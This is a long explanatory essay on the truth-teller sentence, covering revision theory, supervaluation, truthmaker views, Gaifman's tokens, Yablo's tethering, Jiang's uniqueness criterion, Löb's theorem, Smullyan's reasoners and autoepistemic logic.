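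Stern's own proposal allows completions that still have gaps. A conditional is true if its second part is true in every admissible extension of the present lists where its first part is true. "If the truth-teller is true, then it is true" is therefore true. "Or" still follows Kleene's rule, so an "or" sentence is true only if at least one of its halves is true. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) instead changes the underlying logic, and suggests that the result might better suit constructive mathematicians, who don't accept "P or not P" as a general law. Kripke recommends neither Kleene's rules nor supervaluation, and doubts that there is a definite fact about which of them natural language follows.

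### Revising a guess

Kripke's learner must not treat "not yet in the extension" as "not true", because the liar would then switch back and forth between true and not true. Revision theorists accept this switching and study it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the revision theory independently and published it in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap wrote the standard account in 1993.

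The theory starts from a hypothesis *h*, which is a guess that marks every sentence as true or not true, without gaps. The revision rule turns it into a new hypothesis *h′*:

*h′*(*S*) = the classical truth value of *S* when "true" applies to exactly the sentences that *h* marks as true

The revision rule applies the T-schema to every sentence at once. It resembles the Kripke jump but is not monotonic, so it can reverse an earlier verdict. Gupta and Belnap regard the T-schema as a circular definition of "true", and they identify the word's meaning with the revision rule. The meaning cannot be a list of true sentences, because revision changes every candidate list if the language contains the liar.

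The table follows some familiar sentences through four revisions. C and D again say that the other is true.

| Sentence | First guess | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | not true | true | true | true | true |
| The liar | not true | true | not true | true | not true |
| The truth-teller | true | true | true | true | true |
| The truth-teller | not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |
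| Islander A's statement | true | not true | true | true | true |
| Islander B's statement | true | true | not true | not true | not true |
| C | true | not true | true | not true | true |
| D | not true | true | not true | true | not true |

The first revision corrects our initial wrong guess about snow. The liar alternates between true and false with each revision. The truth-teller keeps whatever value we first gave it, however many times we apply the rule. Gupta describes learning the word "true" as learning a rule for improving a proposed extension, but this rule can't improve on our first guess about the truth-teller.

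Revising the first guess about the islanders' statements twice gives the solution to the puzzle, and the other three possible guesses lead there too. The encyclopedia uses a similar example with three sentences to argue that revision matches informal reasoning better than most theories with truth-value gaps do.

Revision doesn't find every solution, though. Suppose that islander E says, "F is a knight", and F says, "If I am a knight, so is E." If F were a knave, the first part of his statement would be false, which would make the whole statement true, and knaves never say true things. So F is a knight, E's statement is true, and both are knights. But suppose we start by guessing that E is a knight and F a knave. E's statement is then false and F's is true, so the revised guess is that E is a knave and F a knight. That makes E's statement true and F's false, which returns us to the first guess,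 so we never reach the answer. Jiang's theory looks for a unique fixed point, and Jiang claims that it handles a wider range of non-paradoxical puzzles than its rivals.

### What to do after infinitely many revisions

Some sentences need more than finitely many revisions, for the same reason that Kripke needed a stage ω. At a successor stage, one that comes directly after another, we apply the revision rule. At a limit stage, such as ω, there is no previous stage to revise. If a sentence has settled on a value by then, it keeps that value. The theory needs a further policy for sentences like the liar that have not settled, and its founders chose different ones:

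- Herzberger marks them as not true.
- Gupta originally gave them back the values they had in the first guess.
- Gupta and Belnap allow either value for each sentence and consider all the choices.

C and D show how much the limit policy can matter. If we guess that C is true and D is not, the two values keep swapping. Under Herzberger's policy, both are marked as not true at stage ω and stay that way. Under Gupta's original policy, the first guess returns and the swapping never ends. Under the 1993 policy, we may also mark both as true, and they then stay true. Any settled value C gets therefore comes from the limit policy, not from the facts or the first guess.

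In *Revision without revision sequences*, Rivello reports the logician Benedikt Löwe's concern that a basic theory of truth shouldn't depend on such minor details. Another criticism is that the revision theory is extremely complex. Rivello cites Vann McGee's example of an imaginary agent who knows every fact that doesn't involve truth and can carry out arbitrarily long deductions without error. Even this agent couldn't recognise all the sentences of arithmetic with a truth predicate that the theory counts as stably true.

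Rivello's remedy combines the two approaches. He runs the finite revisions from every possible guess and collects the sentences that settle on the same value whatever the guess. He then repeats the process using only the guesses that agree with this collection. The collection only grows, so it reaches a fixed point as Kripke's lists do, and no limit policy is necessary. A's and B's statements enter the collection in the first round, but the truth-teller never enters it because some guesses make it true and others make it not true.

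### Stable truth

In the standard theory, a revision sequence continues through all successor and limit stages. A sentence is stably true in a sequence if it is always true from some stage on, and stably false if it is always not true from some stage on. It is categorically true if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the first guess and the choices at limit stages.

| Sentence | Behaviour across revision sequences |
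|---|---|
| Snow is white | stably true in all |
| The truth-teller | stable in all, but true in some and false in others |
| C and D | stable in some, unstable in others |
| The liar | unstable in all |

The truth-teller is therefore neither categorically true nor categorically false. The encyclopedia stresses that this is different from being neither true nor false. The theory also distinguishes the truth-teller from the liar within any single sequence, which Kripke's least fixed point could not do. But to tell a truth-teller we guessed to be true from "Snow is white", we still have to compare sequences, just as we had to compare Kripke's fixed points.

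Gupta and Belnap also consider a looser standard, near stability, which permits brief changes in a sentence's value after each limit stage. For example, an endless list might begin with "Some sentence on this list is not true", with each later sentence saying that the one before it is true. If we start by marking them all as not true, they become true one at a time, and at stage ω all of them are true. The first sentence is then not true at ω + 1. At ω + 2 it is true again but the second sentence is not, and the failure continues down the list. The same thing happens after later limits, so the first sentence is nearly stably true but not stably true. Near stability preserves some natural laws that strict stability loses, such as "The negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not true". Gupta and Belnap don't commit to either standard.

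### Shared results and inherited guesses

Supervaluation and revision both begin with assignments that leave no gaps. Supervaluation identifies what is safe to assert without choosing a value for the truth-teller. However, its least fixed point leaves both the truth-teller and the liar without a value, so it doesn't show why each lacks one. Whether it considers all compatible completions or only the consistent ones, it also fails to establish that C and D must agree, because a completion may include one and leave out the other. Under revision, either guess about the truth-teller survives every check, so its final value is whichever one was guessed.

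Philosophers dispute whether this makes truth itself depend on a guess. Many want the facts that don't involve truth to settle everything about truth. According to the encyclopedia, the revision theory meets this demand, because those facts fix the revision rule, and the rule is what "true" means. Aladdin Yaqūb, who wrote a 1993 book on the theory, disagrees, arguing that the process can't determine which sentences are true until someone posits an initial extension, and that the facts don't single one out. Kremer and Rivello (2023), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, add that even the facts and a first guess together don't determine a whole sequence, because decisions must also be made at limit stages.

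For the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?", the candidates are yes and no. Either answer will be correct if the predictor gives it, so supervaluation makes "The answer will be correct" true. It gives "The answer will be yes" no value, because that sentence is true for one candidate and false for the other. Supervaluation therefore doesn't help a predictor that has to choose one answer. Revision starts with a draft answer and determines which answer would be correct if the predictor gave that draft. A draft of yes leads back to yes, and a draft of no leads back to no. A predictor that checks its draft this way will give the answer it started with, however many times it repeats the check, so to explain why it answered yes, we would have to explain why its first draft was yes. If the question is "Will your answer to this question be no?", every check reverses the draft, and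 the final answer depends on when the checking stops.

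## Does the truth-teller have a truth value that nothing settles?

Supervaluation leaves the truth-teller without a value, and revision returns whatever value we initially guess. But perhaps the truth-teller is true or false, and neither method can show which. Philosophers who think it has no value therefore need an argument, and their opponents reject different parts of that argument.

### The argument that it has no value

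1. The T-schema allows the truth-teller to be true and also allows it to be not true.
2. Only what the sentence says, together with the facts it is about, could decide between these values.
3. The truth-teller says only that it is itself true, so its own truth value is the only fact it is about.
4. So nothing decides between the values.
5. A sentence that nothing makes true or false has no truth value.

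It follows that the truth-teller has no truth value.

The premise about what could decide a sentence's truth value fits ordinary sentences, including some that refer to themselves. For example, we can count the words in "This sentence contains four words" before we know whether it is true. The truth-teller, however, is about its own truth, so we cannot check the fact it describes without already knowing its truth value.

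The last premise is the easiest to resist, because it says that if nothing settles the truth-teller's value, it has none. Kripke doesn't rely on this premise, because he regards giving the truth-teller a value as arbitrary but not mistaken.

### A value that nobody could know

Philosophers call whatever makes a sentence true its truthmaker. White snow is the truthmaker of "Snow is white". Roy Sorensen holds that the truth-teller has a truth value but no truthmaker, so he rejects the last premise. On this view, "The truth-teller is true or it is not" is true in the usual way, because one of its halves is true, and we need neither Kleene's table nor supervaluation.

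If the truth-teller has a truth value that nothing settles, our ignorance of that value is unusual. Nobody knows whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but his hairs settled the matter, and someone could have counted them. Nobody could check the truth-teller's value, because it would affect nothing else. A person who believed the sentence was true might be right, but only by accident. Vollet (2021), in *Assertive Grounds, Semantic Discernment and Dynamic Strategies for the Accumulation of Truth*, similarly remarks that if such a sentence succeeds in what it asserts, it does so "by mere luck".

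One could object that two worlds might then be exactly alike except that the truth-teller is true in one and false in the other. Most people find this hard to believe, but the objection restates Sorensen's view rather than refuting it. Only someone who already thinks that every truth must depend on something will find that view absurd.

### False, both, or no statement at all

Another view is that the truth-teller is false because nothing makes it true. This rejects the premise that only what a sentence says could decide its value, since here a general principle about truth decides it. A problem with the claim that the truth-teller has no value supports this view. If the sentence has no value, it is not true. But it says that it is true, so things are not as it says, and that seems enough to make it false.

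The difficulty is to explain why a sentence needs something to make it true but doesn't need anything to make it false. "There is a coin in my pocket" is false if there is no coin, and nothing else has to exist to make it false. But "There is no coin in my pocket" is then true for the same reason. So an absence can make a sentence true as well as false, and one could still argue that the truth-teller is true because nothing makes it false.

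Some philosophers accept that certain sentences are both true and false. If the truth-teller is one of them, its two values don't compete, and nothing needs to decide between them. The case for this is much weaker than it is for the liar, where anyone who accepts either value must accept both. Accepting one value for the truth-teller doesn't commit us to the other, and being able to call a sentence true consistently is no reason to think it is true.

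One can also deny that the truth-teller says anything. Normally, we understand an assertion by working out what would make it true, and then we check whether that is so. The truth-teller would be true if the truth-teller were true, which is what we were trying to find out. On this view, the T-schema doesn't apply to the truth-teller, because the sentence says nothing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* raises a difficulty for the same proposal about the liar. "This sentence is not in Italian" has a very similar structure but apparently isn't meaningless, so we need to know what makes the liar different. One possible answer is that the search for the liar's truth conditions is circular, whereas we can check a sentence's language without knowing whether it is true. But Kripke's Watergate case is harder to answer. Whether Jones's claim was a truth-teller depended on what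 Nixon happened to say, and Jones's listeners could understand the claim without knowing what Nixon had said.

### The same words on another line

In *Pointers to Truth*, Gaifman (1992) assigns truth values to tokens, which are particular written or spoken occurrences of a sentence. He begins with the liar, but his rules also apply to the truth-teller.

| Line | Sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sentence on line 1 is true | failed |
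| 2 | The sentence on line 1 is true | false |
| 3 | The sentence on line 1 is not true | true |

Evaluating line 1 requires the value of line 1, which creates a closed loop. When no rule can give any token in such a loop a truth value, Gaifman marks all of them as failed. Lines 2 and 3 depend on line 1, but line 1 doesn't depend on them, so they are outside the loop. Another rule makes a token outside the loop false if it calls a failed token true. Line 2 is therefore false, and line 3, which denies what line 2 says, is true.

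Kripke's construction can't do this, because it treats every occurrence of a sentence alike, so all three lines would have a gap. Later evaluations can use Gaifman's failure as a value, whereas Kripke's gap is only the lack of one.

This answers the argument that a sentence without a value must be false. Line 1 isn't true, and we can say so on line 3. But it doesn't follow that line 1 is false, because in Gaifman's view it fails to express what line 2 expresses with the same words. The drawback is that the words no longer determine what someone has said, even when "line 1" means the same thing each time. Gaifman limits this drawback by proving that two tokens of one sentence can have different values only if one of them has failed, so one is never true while the other is false.

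His rules treat the truth-teller and the liar alike. To separate them, he compares all the assignments that the rules leave unchanged, much as Kripke compares fixed points.

### Two truth-tellers that differ in nothing

If two identical cards are each printed with "The sentence on this card is true", the two sentences can consistently have any combination of truth values, like the numbered truth-tellers built in arithmetic. The sentences are in different places, but neither is about its location.

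The cards are no problem for anyone who says that truth-tellers have no truth value, make no statement, are all false, or are all both true and false. Sorensen's view has to allow that the sentence on each card has its own truth value. If the two values differ, nothing explains why this sentence is true and that one is false. If they are the same, nothing explains why, since neither sentence mentions the other. Billon (2013), in *The Truth-Tellers Paradox*, argues that there are equally strong arguments that all truth-tellers must share a truth value and that they differ in truth value.

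A defender of hidden values can reply that nobody knows whether the cards agree. Someone who accepts that nothing explains the value of one truth-teller has little reason to expect an explanation for the pattern among several. The cards make the view look stranger but don't contradict it.

### Two sentences that deny each other

The no-no pair consists of two sentences, M and N, each of which says that the other is not true.

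| Assumption | M would have to be | N would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | not true | not true |
| Neither true | true | true |
| Only M true | true | not true |
| Only N true | not true | true |

In the last two rows, the resulting values match the assumed ones, so the pair has two consistent assignments, as the truth-teller does. But both assignments give the two sentences different values, although the sentences seem alike in every relevant way. If every sentence is either true or not true and the T-schema holds for both of these, exactly one of them is true and nothing determines which.

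This pair is the strongest support for Sorensen's view. With the cards, he only permits an unexplained difference, but here his assumptions prove that there is one. Others take the pair to be a real paradox, because sentences with no relevant difference ought to have the same truth value. Jiang says that the philosopher Roy Cook reads Sorensen as concluding that we should give up this symmetry principle.

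The view that the truth-teller is false because nothing makes it true has a problem with the pair M and N, in which each sentence says that the other is not true. Suppose that nothing makes either sentence true, so that neither is true. Then each sentence describes the other correctly, and so has what it needs to be true. A defender of the view could apply the principle to M alone and then work out N's truth value, but has no reason to start with M rather than N.

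Under Gaifman's rules, the two sentences form a closed loop, so both fail. A bystander who says "M is not true" speaks truly, even though N uses the same words and fails.

Jiang thinks that the symmetry argument relies on the wrong kind of symmetry, and compares M and N to the equations *x* = −*y* and *y* = −*x*. The equations treat *x* and *y* alike, but *x* needn't equal *y*, because any number and its negative satisfy them. The symmetry belongs to the set of solutions, since swapping the two numbers in any solution gives another solution. The same is true of the truth values of M and N.

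That is a good reply for someone who stops at the set of solutions and gives neither sentence a value. It helps Sorensen less, since he thinks that one of the two assignments is the actual one. Any particular solution in which the numbers differ, such as 5 and −5, is asymmetrical, even though the set of solutions is symmetrical.

Jiang also rejects Cook's attempt to prove that M and N share a truth value. The proof assumes that truth obeys certain laws of provability, which lead to Löb's theorem. By that theorem, if a theory proves "If *P* is true, then *P*", it also proves *P*. We all accept that if "Grass can fly" is true, then grass can fly, but a theory of truth shouldn't conclude from this that grass can fly.

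### The knight who says "I am a knight"

The argument for indeterminacy is that because the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false, nothing settles which it is. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, discusses a sentence for which this inference seems wrong.

On Smullyan's island, knights and knaves can both say "I am a knight". A knight is someone who says only true things, so the claim amounts to "Everything I say is true", which applies to itself. Suppose that an islander's only other statements are "Ice is cold" and "Jello isn't hot", both of which are true. His claim to be a knight is then like the "yes" that Moore could have given Russell. We can consistently call it true, as we naturally do when a knight says it, or false, since it would then be the one false thing he has said.

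The standard formal theories don't make the knight's claim true, and Herzberger's version of the revision theory makes it false, because that version starts by marking every sentence as not true. Yet the knight's claim seems true, or at least closer to true than the truth-teller does, although it is the stronger claim.

Yablo's explanation is that the two values of the knight's claim rest on different things.

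| Supposition | What it depends on | Does every step have a path to the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| The knight's claim is true | ice being cold, Jello not being hot, the claim itself being true | yes |
| The knight's claim is false | the claim itself being false | no |
| The truth-teller is true | the truth-teller being true | no |
| "Ice is cold and the truth-teller is true" is true | ice being cold, the truth-teller being true | no |

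The knight's claim is ungrounded in Kripke's sense, because it depends partly on itself. But however many times we go around the circle, we can always leave it and reach ice or Jello. Yablo calls such a supposition "tethered". In the last row, one branch of the supposition reaches a fact through ice, but the other leads to the truth-teller and never reaches a fact.

Tethering alone is not enough. Suppose someone whose only other statement is false says, "Everything I say is false." If this claim is true, the resulting chain is tethered at every step to the falsehood of the other statement, but it also requires the claim to be false. Yablo therefore requires the chain to be consistent. He then considers an example of Vann McGee's that adds a fact to the no-no pair, so that each sentence says that the other is false and that ice is cold. Either can be true in a consistent, tethered way, but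 Yablo thinks that symmetry rules out choosing one.

He finally proposes that a sentence is true if supposing it true is consistent and tethered, while supposing it false is not. By this test, the knight's claim is true, but the truth-teller and McGee's sentences are not. If a knight has said only "I am a knight", the claim has no path to the facts and is an ordinary truth-teller.

Yablo arrived at this test by repairing three earlier versions, so further counterexamples would not be surprising. Someone could also ask why a partial link to the facts should outweigh a consistent supposition without one. But his example does show that two consistent values need not be equally good. One false statement about ice would rule out the truth of the knight's claim, while no change in the facts affects which values the truth-teller may take.

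### Counting the consistent assignments

Jiang agrees with Kripke that the truth-teller has no truth value, but for a different reason. In Jiang's theory, a sentence is true only if the T-schema assigns it that value uniquely. To check this, we count the consistent ways to assign truth values to the sentence and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. A sentence with no consistent assignment is paradoxical, and one with several, like the truth-teller or M, is what Jiang calls "hypodoxical".

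One might expect that having exactly one such assignment would be enough for a truth value, but two sentences about the truth-teller show why it isn't. (The wording of S is a shorter equivalent of Jiang's.)

- **S:** The truth-teller is true or this sentence is not true.
- **T:** The truth-teller is true and this sentence is not true.

If the truth-teller is true, S is true. If it is not, the first half of S fails and S becomes a liar sentence. The only consistent assignment for S and the truth-teller therefore makes both true. T, by contrast, becomes a liar sentence if the truth-teller is true and is false otherwise, so the only consistent assignment for T and the truth-teller makes both false.

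If a unique assignment were enough, S would establish that the truth-teller is true, and T would establish that it is false. Jiang therefore also requires every sentence that a given sentence depends on to have a unique assignment of its own. The truth-teller depends on neither S nor T, and by itself it has two assignments, so none of the three sentences is true or false.

Jiang argues that this makes the truth-teller paradoxical in a weak sense. No assignment of truth values to the truth-teller, S and T together is consistent. Jiang generalizes this result by proving that every hypodoxical sentence either is, or depends on, a sentence that two others can force to take opposite values.

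One might reply that we can derive a contradiction from any sentence by adding the liar. Jiang answers that the liar is paradoxical by itself, but S and T each have a consistent assignment. The derivation also fails for "Snow is white". If we put that sentence in place of the truth-teller, S becomes true and T becomes a liar, so we don't have to call "Snow is white" false.

Whether to call this "paradoxical" depends partly on what the word applies to. Rosenblatt and Gallovich note that it traditionally applies to arguments, and to a sentence only because the sentence contributes to a paradoxical argument. The truth-teller does contribute here, but the contradiction comes from the liar-like halves of S and T, and the truth-teller's value only determines which of them produces it. For Sorensen, this has the odd consequence that one of S and T is a liar and the other is not, and nobody could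 ever know which.

Another drawback of Jiang's theory is that "Snow is white or the truth-teller is true" is not true, although snow is white, because a sentence can be true only if everything it depends on is true or false. Jiang defends similar verdicts about the liar by arguing that, on weak assumptions, calling "The liar is true or it is not" true would commit us to "The liar is true or the liar is true". That argument relies on the liar being its own denial, so it gives no reason to be equally strict about the truth-teller. Jiang also develops a more permissive version, in which a sentence is true if it is logically equivalent to what some true sentence says. This version makes the sentence about snow true and still gives the truth-teller no value.

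### Must something make every truth true?

In one sense, even a true truth-teller would have something that makes it true, because its own truth would do so. Likewise, if M is true, it is true because N is not true. These explanations are circular, but they are still explanations. A principle that only requires every truth to have an explanation would therefore not rule out a true truth-teller.

Kripke's grounded truths meet a stricter requirement, since each traces back to facts that have nothing to do with truth. Yablo lets the explanation circle forever, provided every step also has a path to such facts. Jiang doesn't require any such facts. Suppose P says "Q is true" and Q says "P is true or Q is not true". The only consistent assignment makes both true, so Jiang counts both as true. Kripke's stages never give either a truth value, even with supervaluation. Jiang defends counting them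 as true by pointing out that if we replace P in Q with what P says, Q becomes "Q is true or Q is not true".

P and Q are a good reason to doubt that every truth must rest on something outside itself. So are ordinary negative truths, such as "There are no unicorns", if a truthmaker has to be a thing that exists. But in all these cases something favours the truth over its opposite, whereas nothing favours either value of the truth-teller. The alternatives fail for P and Q, and the absence of unicorns rules out the claim that there are some.

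We can therefore give up the claim that every truth has a truthmaker without accepting that the truth-teller has a hidden truth value. Sorensen's view requires us to give up a weaker claim that is harder to doubt, namely that a sentence cannot be true unless something favours its truth over its falsity. The no-no pair is the best reason to give up this weaker claim, but only for someone already convinced that every sentence, including M and N, is either true or not true.

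## When self-support settles the matter: proof, belief and logic programs

The truth-teller keeps whatever value we give it because the T-schema returns that value unchanged. Replacing "true" with another word changes the rules. "This sentence is provable", "If I believe it, it is so" and the one-line program "p if p" are circular in the same way, but the rules for some of them determine a value.

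### Henkin's question

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If it contains enough arithmetic, each of its formulas can be given a number, so that "Formula number 50 has a proof" becomes a claim about numbers that the system can express. Gödel used this method to build a sentence that says it is not provable, and showed that a consistent system can't prove it. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the system can prove a sentence that says it *is* provable, or whether that sentence is independent, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute it.

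The Henkin sentence, which says that it is provable, looks like another truth-teller. If the system proves it, it is true. If the system doesn't prove it, it is false, and failing to prove a falsehood is not a defect.

Henkin did not ask whether the sentence was refutable. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest that he had probably ruled this out. A system that refuted the sentence would prove that there is something it can't prove. That would amount to proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent system can prove everything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

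### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb answered the question in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He listed five conditions on provability, but Halbach and Visser show that three are enough. Let □P mean "P is provable in the system", and let the arrow mean "if … then".

- **Condition 1:** if the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- **Condition 2:** the system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
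- **Condition 3:** the system proves □P → □□P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P.

1. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that says "If I am provable, then P". The system proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. The system therefore proves L → (□L → P), and by conditions 1 and 2 it proves □L → □(□L → P).
3. By condition 2 again, it proves □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P).
4. By condition 3, it proves □L → □□L.
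5. Combining steps 2 to 4, it proves □L → □P.
6. We assumed that it proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
7. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
8. By condition 1, it proves □L.
9. From steps 6 and 8, it proves P.

The system proves that the Henkin sentence H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H. By Löb's theorem, it also proves H, so H is true.

The proof uses a different sentence, L, so it isn't a circular argument from H to H. It uses the assumption □P → P only at step 6.

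Löb's paper ends by replacing "provable" with "true". Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true, which is what B says. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. This is Curry's paradox, and it arises because the T-schema gives us "If A is true, then A" for every A. A consistent system, by contrast, proves □P → P only when it proves P. For example, it can't prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which amounts to the claim that the system is consistent.

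Löb's theorem also implies that any two sentences that the system proves equivalent to their own provability are provably equivalent to each other, so we can't label them true or false in any combination, as we could with the numbered truth-tellers. Halbach and Visser describe how later logicians generalized this to any sentence that refers to itself only inside "provable".

The no-no pair also changes when "not true" is replaced with "not provable". Suppose M says that N is not provable, and N says that M is not provable. If the system proved either one, it would prove that some sentence is unprovable, and hence its own consistency. So if the system is consistent, it proves neither, which makes both sentences true. In the original pair, exactly one sentence had to be true, and nothing decided which.

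### Kreisel's refutable version

Before Löb's paper, Georg Kreisel replied to Henkin that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if the system proves it of a number exactly when the sentence with that number is provable. Henkin then suggested simple examples of what this test allows.

Let "provable*" mean "provable and different from S", where S is the sentence "S is provable*". Then S says that S is provable and different from itself, which logic alone refutes. But "provable*" still passes Kreisel's test, because the extra clause makes no difference for any other sentence, and a consistent system proves neither S nor that S is provable*.

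We get the opposite result with the predicate "provable or identical to S′", where S′ is the sentence that applies this predicate to itself. S′ then says that S′ is provable or identical to S′, which we can prove by logic alone.

Henkin objected that such a predicate expresses a different property, even though it applies to the same sentences. Löb's conditions support him, because "provable*" violates condition 2. The system refutes 0 = 1, so it proves "If 0 = 1, then S". If condition 2 held, the system could prove that if 0 = 1 is provable*, then so is S. Since it refutes "S is provable*", it would then prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so prove its own consistency.

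Whether the sentence is provable also depends on how we construct the self-reference. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, points out that applying Gödel's standard construction to "provable*" gives a different, provable sentence that ascribes the same property to itself. He also reports that Visser found a predicate for which even the standard construction gives a refutable sentence, and that Lavinia Picollo found one for which it gives an independent sentence. All these predicates pass Kreisel's test. If a predicate meets Löb's conditions, every sentence that ascribes the predicate's property to itself is provable.

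The rules of arithmetic even settle some truth-tellers. Arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for limited classes, such as sentences saying that some number passes a mechanical check. Grabmayr et al. explain that every sentence in such a class, whether true or false, is a fixed point of the truth predicate for that class. So no general theorem about fixed points can decide the truth-teller, and we have to examine a specific sentence.

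Halbach reports that the most natural truth-teller for this class is refutable, given a suitable way of numbering formulas. Roughly, any number that made it true would have to contain a smaller number that also made it true, and whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. But Vann McGee observed that provability in a certain weak system of arithmetic also works as a truth predicate for this class, and by Löb's theorem the truth-teller built from this predicate is provable. So both predicates are correct about every sentence in the class, yet one yields a refutable truth-teller and the other a provable one.

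### A reasoner who talks himself into a belief

Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* turns Löb's theorem into a story about belief. A patient's doctor tells him that if he believes a cure will work, it will. He believes the doctor, but he doesn't yet believe the cure will work. He then goes to the island of knights and knaves, where an islander tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work."

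The patient reasons as follows. Suppose I come to believe that the islander is a knight. Then I'll believe what he said, and I'll also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I'll believe that the cure will work, and by what my doctor said, it will. This shows that if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he claimed, so he is a knight. Now that I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.

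The argument follows Löb's proof, with the islander's remark in place of L. Here are the conditions that the patient must meet.

| What the patient needs | What it replaces in Löb's proof |
|---|---|
| He believes every truth of propositional logic and everything that follows by logic from his beliefs | the system's logic |
| If he believes P, he believes that he believes P | condition 1 |
| He believes that if he believes both P and "If P, then Q", he believes Q | condition 2 |
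| He believes that if he believes P, he believes that he believes P | condition 3 |
| He accepts some claim as equivalent to "If I ever believe this claim, then P" | the sentence L |

Smullyan calls a reasoner who meets the first four conditions "type 4". If such a reasoner also has a suitable claim for the last row, then believing "If I believe P, then P" leads him to believe P. P may still be false. The cure, for example, works only if the doctor was right.

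No real predictor fully meets these conditions. There are infinitely many truths of propositional logic, and as Smullyan notes, no mortal could believe them all. But the argument uses only a few of them, so a real predictor could go through the same steps. The harder requirement is that the predictor draw each conclusion and keep track of what it believes. A person or a language model can accept the doctor's claim and still doubt the cure. A program that searches for proofs in a fixed formal system comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

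A predictor that did meet the conditions would have a problem with the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?" Suppose it always gives the answer it believes it will give. Then "If I believe I'll answer yes, I will" and "If I believe I'll answer no, I will" are both true of it. But if it believed both, the theorem would lead it to believe that it will answer yes and also that it will answer no. To remain consistent, it cannot accept both statements, even though both are true. If it stopped reasoning at its first conclusion, its answer would depend on which argument it happened to complete first.

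Smullyan's "conceited" reasoner has the same problem on a larger scale. He believes, for every P, that if he believes P, then P is true. An islander tells him, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." He reasons that if the islander were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would come to believe that the islander is a knight. Since he assumes his beliefs are never wrong, the islander would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. He concludes, as a more modest reasoner would not, that the islander is a knight. This belief makes the islander's statement false, so the islander is a knave.

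### Moore's two sets of beliefs

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Robert Moore (not the G. E. Moore of Russell's story) developed autoepistemic logic, which describes an ideal reasoner who reflects on his own beliefs. This reasoner knows both what he believes and what he does not, whereas a formal system usually can't prove that something is unprovable.

To find what Moore calls a stable expansion of some premises, we first guess a set of beliefs. We then add to the premises "I believe X" for every X in the set and "I don't believe X" for every X outside it. The set is a stable expansion if the sentences that follow by logic from the enlarged premises are exactly those in the set.

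Suppose the only premise is "If I believe P, then P".

- If we guess that he believes P, we add "I believe P". Together with the premise, this yields P, so the guess passes.
- If we guess that he doesn't believe P, we add "I don't believe P". Nothing now yields P, so this guess also passes.

In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) compare this premise to the truth-teller. They compare "If I don't believe P, then P" to the liar, and that premise has no stable expansion. In the second expansion above, the reasoner has no opinion about P, rather than believing that P is false.

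Moore's reasoner has a choice and Smullyan's doesn't, because only Smullyan's has heard from an islander. Suppose we add a second premise, that L is true exactly when "If I believe L, then P" is true. There are now four possible guesses about L and P.

| Guess: he believes | What follows | Does the guess pass? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | L | no |
| only L | neither | no |
| only P | L and P | no |
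| both | L and P | yes |

The only stable expansion now contains P, as Löb's theorem would lead us to expect. So "If I believe P, then P" does not by itself settle whether to believe P, but adding the self-referring claim does.

### Removing beliefs that support only themselves

Many logicians thought that Moore's reasoner should not be free to believe P just because he believes it. According to *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021), such self-supported beliefs motivated most of the alternatives to Moore's logic, including Kurt Konolige's. Konolige's conditions require a set of beliefs to be "grounded" in the premises. (This is a property of a whole set of beliefs, unlike Kripke's groundedness, which is a property of single sentences.)

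Moore lets the reasoner assume "I believe X" for everything in the guessed set. Under Konolige's moderate condition, he may assume only that he believes the premises and that he doesn't believe the ordinary facts outside the set. He must derive everything else. If we guess that he believes P, he can't assume "I believe P" and can't derive P from the premise alone, so the guess fails. The guess that he doesn't believe P still passes. In effect, the condition keeps only the belief sets with as few ordinary facts as possible.

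The moderate condition doesn't remove every self-supported belief. Suppose we add the premise "If I don't believe P, then Q". We then get two stable expansions, one with P but not Q and one with Q but not P. Neither contains the other, so both pass the condition. In the first, the reasoner can argue that if he didn't believe P, he would believe Q. Since he doesn't believe Q, he must believe P, and so P is true. But his only reason for P is that he believes it.

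Konolige's strong condition deals with this case by excluding any premise whose conclusion is not in the guessed set. For the first expansion, this excludes the premise about Q, so the argument for P fails and only the expansion with Q remains.

Denecker and colleagues argue that Moore's own account of inference already favoured leaving P out. Moore said that when rules depend only on what we have already derived, we can build up the set of conclusions in stages. The rule "If P is a theorem, then P holds" never applies in this process, because P would have to be a theorem first. Kripke's least fixed point excludes the truth-teller in the same way, except that Moore's reasoner then concludes that he doesn't believe P.

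### The program "p if p"

A logic program is a list of rules, and running it means working out which statements the rules make true. The rule "p if p" is the shortest loop. Computer scientists have proposed several ways of interpreting such rules, and Denecker and colleagues show that four of them use the same function in different ways.

The function works with a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*). The first is 1 if we have established p, and the second is 1 if we have not ruled p out. So (1, 1) means that p is true, (0, 0) that it is false, and (0, 1) that it is undefined. For the rule "p if p", we have established p if we have already established p, and likewise for ruling it out. The function therefore returns every pair unchanged:

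A(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, *y*)

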